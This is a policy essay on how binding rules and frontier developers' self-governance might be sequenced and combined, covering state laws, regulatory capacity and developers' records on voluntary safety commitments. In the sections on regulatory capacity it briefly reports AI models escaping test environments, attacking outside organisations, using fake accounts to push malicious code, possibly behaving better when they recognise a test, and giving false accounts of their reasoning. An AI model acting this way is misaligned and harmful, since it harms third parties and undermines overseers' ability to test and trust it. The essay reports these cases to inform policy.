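# Binding Rules and Developer Self-Governance in Frontier AI: Which Should Come First, and How They Can Be Combined

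## Binding rules, self-governance and the possible orders

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and governments differ on how to oversee them. A government can set mandatory rules and penalise companies that break them, leave safety practice to the companies, or combine the two. Combining them requires sequencing, which means deciding which form of oversight to set up first and what triggers the move to the next.

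The decision is still open in the United States. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI. The federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and seem eager to use their majorities, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form any AI effort would take. As of early December, lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

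### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

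They admit that this is too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have therefore used something they can count, the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law, SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Computation is a crude measure. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe it as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

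A safety framework is a published plan in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority sets, with a legal consequence for breaking it. Self-governance covers the safety rules that a developer writes, applies and can change itself. Much of the literature uses "self-regulation" instead, and Schuett and colleagues extend that term to joint efforts such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

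### Four questions that often get merged

People who argue for or against "regulation" tend to answer four questions at once: whether a requirement is mandatory, how specific it is, who writes it, and who checks that the company complied. Each answer can vary independently of the others, and assuming otherwise causes a lot of confusion.

Politicians blur the distinction between mandatory and voluntary requirements. When President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord in September 2026, he called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so it is not a binding rule in the sense above.

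Requirements range from principles to specific rules. A principle states the required result, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a specific rule states the required conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Schuett and colleagues argue that rules are easier to enforce because an inspector mostly has to check whether the company followed the steps. But rules go out of date, and companies learn to follow their wording without serving their purpose. They give the example of Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. Principles hold up better as technology changes and leave companies room to invent new safeguards, but they lead to disputes over exactly what is required.

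A legislature, an agency, a standards organisation or the company itself can write the content of a rule. Public and private authorship can overlap. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed standards body is legally presumed to comply with the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but the body that wrote it has in effect defined part of what compliance means.

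Arrangements for checking developers vary just as freely. The September accord commits companies to an outside auditor, but no law enforces that commitment. Two California laws of September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. One of the sponsors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defended the laws to CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, on the ground that industry cannot "grade its own homework". Those laws alone, however, still let developers assess themselves without hiring an auditor. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

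### One requirement, traced through the four questions

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model that scores above a certain level. On its own this is only a promise, and the company can break it and face embarrassment, or quietly drop it.

Under the California law, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the same company skipped its own test under this law, it would fail to comply with its framework, and the state's Attorney General could sue for a penalty of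 up to $1 million per violation.

So the requirement is mandatory, but the California Legislature did not choose the test or the score. It told developers to describe how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors, and left the content of all three to them. A company's framework may therefore be much more specific than the statute.

The obvious weakness of this is that a developer with an undemanding test can comply by running it. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A legislature that disliked this could change one answer and keep the others. For example, it could have an agency write the test, or have an outside auditor confirm that the company ran it. Neither change would make the requirement more mandatory.

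A single law can also mix general duties with precise ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* centres on the same developer-written framework, but it also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery. IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts how New York's lawmakers brought the two statutes into close alignment within months, though the reporting deadline is one of the differences that remain.

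### The four orders

Voluntary practice can come first and law later. The September accord is an example, since its signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". This sequence is attractive because companies can test practices and legislators can then write the ones that work into law. The worry is that the law may never follow. Not everyone who favours voluntary practice wants it to. The executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

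A second possibility is to impose a mandatory general duty, let developers work out the details at first, and tighten the requirements as knowledge improves. Schuett and colleagues, the clearest proponents of this approach, want governments to require adherence to high-level principles now, closely monitor how companies interpret them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise, with more specific rules likely to follow. They give three reasons not to wait for companies to act voluntarily. Developers' incentives do not fully match the public interest, so the market will push them to underinvest in safety. Some of the harm would fall on outsiders and could exceed what a company can pay. And democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society.

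Their case for starting with principles depends on several assumptions they list, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practice than at writing detailed rules. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more specific rules sooner.

Detailed rules can also come first and loosen later. Schuett and colleagues give the example of American nuclear power. Regulators began with specific requirements for plants, and from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles, because the requirements had not prevented serious accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed overly burdensome. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a major weakness in the comparison. The US military had developed nuclear technology, so the early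 regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas in AI the companies know more than the regulators.

The remaining order is to introduce both together from the start. The Illinois law is the closest American example. Under it, developers disclose their own safety practices and must also report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, though many duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

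These categories overlap. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be specific rules from the first day, which brings their proposal close to doing both at once. And "from the start" can only mean the start of the legal regime, because developers had been publishing frameworks since 2023. In SB 53, California's lawmakers found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The statute is the later stage of a voluntary-first sequence if the count begins with those frameworks, and the opening stage of a general-duty-first one if it begins with the law. The camps differ mainly over what should happen next and what should trigger it.

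At least one proposal fits none of the four orders, because it would halt development before any form of oversight. In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to stop frontier AI development altogether. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good law.

### An early statement of the staged view

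As early as July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but judged it unlikely to give enough protection by itself. The paper had 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, but it is still notable that company employees put their names to a call for government intervention.

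Their argument starts from three difficulties. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Second, once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent misuse. Third, models spread, so even a company that behaves well can lose control of what it has made. Within a week of Meta's offering researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, users had posted the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) on multiple websites.

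From this they derive three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The weakest compliance mechanism is for governments to encourage voluntary certification. A stronger one is to make the standards mandatory and give a supervisory authority power to name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. The strongest is to require a licence before a company deploys a frontier model, and perhaps before it develops one.

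Voluntary schemes belong at the bottom of this ladder mainly because they build organisations and skills that stricter regulation will need. Regulators in other fields commonly draw on private expertise. The paper suggests that, while these schemes operate, governments could immediately encourage standards and consider getting better information from developers, keeping stricter measures for when the risk justifies them.

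All this is policy argument, not measurement. "Unlikely to be sufficient" was a forecast made before most of the companies' frameworks existed. The paper's caution about licensing was also based on much weaker systems than today's. In 2023 it said that deployed models did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, and that licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. By December 2026 the Associated Press was describing frontier models that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. That does not settle whether licensing is now warranted.

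### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI developers | Schuett and colleagues |
| 2023–2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish the first safety frameworks; Google DeepMind follows in 2024 | Schuett and colleagues |
| May 2024 | The EU passes the AI Act | Schuett and colleagues |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | IAPP |
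| 19 December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, which it amends in March 2026 | IAPP |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Morrison Foerster |
| 9 September 2026 | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 on AI auditors | Mondaq |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six company leaders sign the voluntary accord | Rugaber and colleagues |
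| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate | Lau and colleagues |

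## Whether governments have the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules

Regulatory capacity is a regulator's staff, expertise, money, information and legal powers. The case for starting with broad principles rests largely on the belief that governments do not yet have enough capacity to write detailed rules for frontier AI. Schuett and colleagues (2024) make this case most fully and list the seven assumptions it depends on. Events in the two years since then bear on those assumptions.

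### Lacking knowledge and lacking staff

Their comparison of principles and rules focuses on what officials and companies each need to know. Officials can write a specific rule only if they already know which conduct reduces the risk. For a principle, they only need to know the result they want, and the company, which has most of the knowledge, has to work out how to achieve it. Principles also have drawbacks. They move some responsibility to the company, which can leave nobody clearly accountable when things go wrong. They give officials more discretion, which officials can use arbitrarily. They also make checking compliance slower and more expensive, because each case needs its own judgement.

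A government that lacks knowledge is better off with principles, but one that lacks staff and money is better off with specific rules, since a small office can check whether a company filed a form. Many governments lack all three, so limited capacity doesn't clearly favor either approach.

Schuett and colleagues deal with this by having governments build expertise while they mandate principles and monitor compliance. A company could comply by adopting a good safety framework, which regulators and independent outsiders would then examine. Regulators need powers to demand information and investigate, and enough discretion to correct a company whose practice falls short. They might require a safety case before each deployment, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues also suggest stationing some regulators permanently in developers'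 offices. Governments would have to hire people who can assess safety frameworks and safety cases, eventually without outside help. Any later move to more specific rules would depend on those people and on whether good practice had emerged.

The hiring is essential to the plan, because if a government passed the principles without it, only the regulated companies could interpret the law.

### Reporting and misuse

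Schuett and colleagues apply their approach to nine safety practices from a list the UK government published in 2023. For each, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' incentives diverge from the public's. They then ask who should write the detail, which depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, and whether a higher body can supervise whoever writes it.

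Governments can already write specific rules requiring companies to report information about their models. They know roughly what they want to learn, and companies already publish model cards, which are standard summaries of a model and its test results. A vague duty would let companies disclose as little as possible, which they have reason to do because disclosure can expose intellectual property. Regulators routinely collect information from companies, so they have less need to leave the drafting to standards bodies, where industry tends to have more influence.

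The deadlines for reporting safety incidents in the New York and California laws fit this prediction. Officials can enforce them by checking dates, although deciding whether an event counts as a critical incident is harder.

The paper argues that rules on monitoring misuse should stay general because the best techniques keep changing. Such monitoring covers reviewing and keeping usage logs, restricting who can use a model, filtering harmful requests and answers, and withdrawing a model quickly if necessary. For several years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human feedback, but by 2024 some research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older method could have kept developers from switching. The paper therefore recommends that standards bodies set objectives,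 such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and leave the method to the developer.

That seems right about the method, but it still takes expertise to decide how to measure resistance to jailbreaks and to attack the model skilfully enough for the measurement to be informative. Rules for some parts of misuse monitoring could also be specific already. For example, a minimum period for keeping logs would not depend on which filter a company uses.

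### The assumptions after two years

The assumption that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly looks stronger than it did in 2024. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that models' performance on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute had cut this estimate to 4.7 months by May 2026, and that two new models had exceeded that trend. A rule based on the November estimate would have been out of date by May.

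Safety practices also remain immature. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped testing environments and breached outside organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A legislature that had written the industry's containment practices into law in 2025 might well have copied their flaws. Detailed rules would be the better choice straight away if the risks were well understood or the practices mature.

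Developers may not be the best placed to invent safety measures. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. This is only weak evidence, because finding a vulnerability is easier than designing a fix. But if outsiders with good access could design safeguards as well as developers can, there would be less reason to let the companies choose their own methods.

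The assumption that large developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty held up in 2026. In June, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions that in effect barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Both companies were launching new models again by September. The uncertainty surely harmed them to some extent, and a smaller company might not have coped so well. If developers needed predictability to function, that would favour specific rules.

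Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, but concede that they do not know whether this favors principles or rules. A company that will not interpret a principle honestly may also game a rule. Their framework implies that if incentives did match, governments could ask for less and supervise less. So the assumption mainly supports having a mandate and close oversight, and gives little reason to prefer either principles or rules.

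Their concession that doubts about the assumptions favour more specific rules holds for five of the seven assumptions: that risks are poorly understood, that practices are immature, that developers have an advantage in inventing safeguards, that regulators have limited expertise, and that companies tolerate uncertainty. It doesn't hold for the assumption about incentives, or for the assumption that regulators are better at judging practices than prescribing them, on which the whole plan depends.

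### Whether judging is easier than prescribing

Schuett and colleagues defend this claim only briefly, saying that regulators have, or soon will have, some of the expertise needed to assess a safety case and can borrow the rest from independent experts. It also seems intuitively easier to find the flaws in one company's argument than to write a rule that anticipates every model and method. The UK institute's record is some evidence for this, since the institute found vulnerabilities in models without first writing a standard for how to build them.

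One of the institute's own tests is evidence against governments having this capacity. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during the evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Both are very well equipped to evaluate models, yet they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were in a test. A regulator would need to know which, because if the models recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

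Even routine measurements involve choices that an assessor has to understand. To compare models fairly, the institute capped its cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It acknowledged that this cap understates what the models can do, and has allowed up to 100 million tokens in other experiments. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose a low cap and still describe it accurately.

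*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk effectively when AI agents choose their own methods. An agent's behaviour can drift during use, and its explanation of its reasoning may be false. The argument mostly concerns companies such as banks and online platforms, which use AI systems they did not build and know little about how those systems work. Frontier developers know much more about their own models, so the argument applies to them only in part, though they also face the problem of unreliable explanations. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, but the conclusion that regulation should reach further up the supply chain does not favour such companies.

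None of this makes detailed rules more workable, because an official who cannot tell whether a company's test is adequate cannot write an adequate test either. Judging a test may well be easier than writing one, but it may still be too hard for today's regulators. A government could limit itself to requirements it can check, such as reports, deadlines and access for testers. Or it could place the burden of proof on the developer and refuse release when the evidence is unconvincing. A lack of knowledge would then at least be a reason not to deploy, but someone would still have to decide which evidence is convincing.

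### What the agencies have

The main US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The name changed after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department.

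The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reported. A federal loan brings this year's funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer. The centre is small but has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

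The UK institute has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, instead puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, excluding the loan. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Like the US centre, it has no direct regulatory powers.

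The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. As adopted in 2024, the act also lets the Commission demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the original timetable, the power to fine began in August 2026.

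Expertise and legal power can also sit in different parts of the same government. When the US blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department formally made the decision. The centre, which is part of that department, had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence and that the outcome reflected a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had legal authority and competent testers but largely failed to connect them, a problem that a bigger testing budget would not have fixed.

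### The British path

Britain has tried building expertise before creating legal powers. It set up its institute in 2023 and relied on developers to provide models voluntarily. This worked as a way of acquiring skill. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of its simulated cyberattack exercises. The model succeeded in six of ten attempts at one exercise and three of ten at the other, which no model had previously completed. Shah notes that the institute's assessment offered a middle course between dismissing Mythos as marketing hype and treating it as a major shift.

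The institute also gained influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' regimes, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer.

Events in September 2026 showed the weakness of voluntary access. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. ITPro, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model although similar US organisations had access, and that UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute missed three more models later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and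 GPT-6 Luna.

The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK until US authorities had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that it still received some of the most capable models early, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release.

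In 2026, calls for a statutory regime came from both Parliament and OpenAI. A statute would end the institute's reliance on goodwill, but it might not have helped much in September. A law that made testing a condition of release in Britain would not have covered a model that Anthropic offered only to American organisations. For models on general release, a developer that had agreed to the White House's request would have to wait for the American tests to finish before beginning the British ones. The law could delay the British launch, but Parliament would have no power to speed up the American tests.

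### Whether capacity can come before a mandate

A common objection to waiting until agencies have the capacity to regulate is that they get staff and information because a law gives them a job. If lawmakers won't pass the law until the agency has the staff, the agency won't get the staff and the law won't pass.

Recent American experience gives this some support. The US centre's annual appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years, while the models it tests have changed greatly. In the summer of 2026 a House committee advanced a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew it because, as FedScoop reports, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The centre's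 costs are hard to justify while its duties are undefined.

The centre also has trouble recruiting. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the committee that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer suggests that a permanent legal footing might help attract them.

Britain built a large and respected testing body with no regulatory powers, which shows that a government can hire and fund experts before it decides what to require of companies. The example is much weaker evidence that a government can get the information it needs without such powers. The institute could test only what developers gave it, and that access reportedly stopped in September at another government's request. Testers' expertise also becomes outdated quickly if they cannot see the newest models.

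Schuett and colleagues propose mandating principles while building government capacity, which avoids most of the circularity. Judging by the British evidence, the power to get information is the part of the mandate that a government needs earliest. It is also the part that Schuett and colleagues think officials can already write as a specific rule.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

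In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are each technically possible and whether American institutions could run them. They are wary of rushing, arguing that a proposal may not fit the harm that prompted it and that seemingly compatible aims, such as privacy and bias detection, can conflict once they are written into concrete rules.

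The four tools require very different levels of capacity from a regulator. Registration requires the least, since it needs only a definition of who must register and an office to keep the list. The computation thresholds in existing laws provide a crude definition. Disclosure is nearly as easy to require, but an agency that cannot test models itself has little way of knowing whether a disclosure is true or complete.

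Licensing requires the most government capacity because officials must decide before release whether a model is safe enough, which is hard to judge. The American restrictions of June 2026 resembled licensing in that officials allowed some releases and blocked others, but technical evaluators had only a marginal role in the decision. This is evidence against improvised licensing, but weaker evidence against a scheme with published criteria and a competent agency in charge.

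Auditing moves the technical work to private firms, which can pay higher salaries than a government. The state then has to judge the auditors, which takes fewer people than inspecting every developer, but its staff must still be able to recognise a bad audit. A government with very little capacity could therefore begin with registration and disclosure and use them to learn what it would need for further regulation.

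### Trust in the regulator

The discussion so far has assumed that regulators are honest but short of help. Many people who oppose a larger role for government doubt their honesty, or at least their independence.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Principles-based regulation makes capture more likely because officials learn from the companies they supervise and need their cooperation. Schuett and colleagues mention the danger in one sentence and say regulators should also build their own expertise.

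Some critics think the American centre already favours industry. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed what had been the AI Safety Institute, dropping "safety" from the title. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that its new role as "industry's primary point of contact" departed from a mission that had included academics and civil society. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still uses almost the same phrase. This is fairly weak evidence of capture, because FedScoop reported at the time, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, that the body's main work, including its role as industry's contact, would continue much as before.

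The evidence of political direction is stronger. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that it had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. An agency without legal powers influences developers mainly by publishing its findings, so this removed most of the centre's leverage.

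In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since the centre's evaluations had little influence in June. But if the centre lost the right to publish, its findings would be of little use to anyone except the president.

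A regulator's independence from politicians directly affects the choice between principles and rules, though none of the seven assumptions covers it. General principles work only if officials have wide discretion, and a politically directed agency can use that discretion to favour one company or punish another. Specific rules limit officials as well as companies. So someone who distrusts the executive has a reason to want detailed rules sooner, even imperfect ones, or to want a body outside the executive's control to judge compliance.

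Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made a different charge, that developers seek rules in order to keep rivals out. He is now one of the leaders of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Rules could plausibly keep rivals out, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a small one, but the effect depends on the rule. California's revenue threshold, for example, spares start-ups the heaviest duties. Ferguson's concern would apply much more to a licence that every newcomer needed, with tests designed around the practices of existing developers.

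## Whether developers keep the rules they set themselves

Doubts about governments' competence and independence support self-governance only if companies keep their own promises. There is a simple economic reason to expect that they often won't, and the record since 2023 gives some idea of how reliable they have been.

### The incentive to weaken a safeguard

Suppose two developers, A and B, each run a costly safeguard, such as several months of testing before a release. The figures are illustrative. If both keep the safeguard, each earns $1 billion from its next model. If one weakens it, that company launches sooner and gains $200 million by taking customers from its rival. The rival loses $300 million, partly because it loses those customers and partly because an accident at either company would make people less willing to buy from both.

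| | B keeps the safeguard | B weakens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A earns $1,000m, B earns $1,000m | A earns $700m, B earns $1,200m |
| **A weakens it** | A earns $1,200m, B earns $700m | A earns $900m, B earns $900m |

Each company earns $200 million more by weakening its safeguard, whatever the other does. So both weaken their safeguards and earn $900 million each, although each would have earned $1 billion if neither had. This can happen even if both companies are honest and care about safety. These sums exclude the harm to everyone else, which is the main reason for governments to care.

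A penalty changes the outcome if it is large enough. A company that weighs only the money will comply when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

If a developer would gain $200 million from a breach and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. If better auditing raised the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty above $400 million would be enough. No penalty deters a breach that nobody can detect. California's maximum of $1 million per violation looks small by this standard, because at a 20% chance of detection it would deter only breaches worth less than $200,000 each, unless one decision produced many violations.

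An adequate penalty would leave both companies in the example better off, because each would earn $1 billion again. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring something it won't do alone. That may partly explain why OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A company might also support such a framework simply because it prefers one federal law to many state ones.

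The example omits reputation. If weakening a safeguard cost a company more than $200 million in lost customers, recruits and goodwill, it would keep the safeguard without any law. Reputation seems to have some effect, but the gains from weakening a safeguard may also be much larger than $200 million. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). We can't tell from theory alone whether the gains or the damage to reputation would be larger.

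### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can do.

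Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every question and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

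The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are the developers closest to the frontier, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them commercially. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is close to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average on that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but its company-level scores fit the lower one.)

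This fits the incentive example, but the study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for anything they didn't disclose, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero for security, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they don't make audio or video models. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because a company might have done the same things without them. The 53% is best read as the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm.

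### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers made further promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, mainly to write safety frameworks. Twelve companies have published one. This is a success for a voluntary scheme, since most of these frameworks did not exist before 2024.

The content of the frameworks is less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

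Low scores are unsurprising in a young field, and it may be unfair to hold an AI company to the standards of a nuclear plant. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes risk officers, internal audit and board oversight. Banks and airlines have had these for decades, so the novelty of AI doesn't really excuse the companies for lacking them.

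Many of the promises are also worded so loosely that they are hard to break. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when they describe pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. None committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The study graded only what companies wrote, so a company that promised little could still behave well, or the reverse. But a vague framework makes violations harder to detect, because it is hard to show that a company broke a commitment that permits almost anything.

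### The latest scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade what companies do as well as what they promise. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, four fell and only Meta rose.

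Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board".

The grades deserve some caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A more sympathetic panel might well have given higher marks, but the weakened pledges are harder to dispute because anyone can compare versions of the frameworks.

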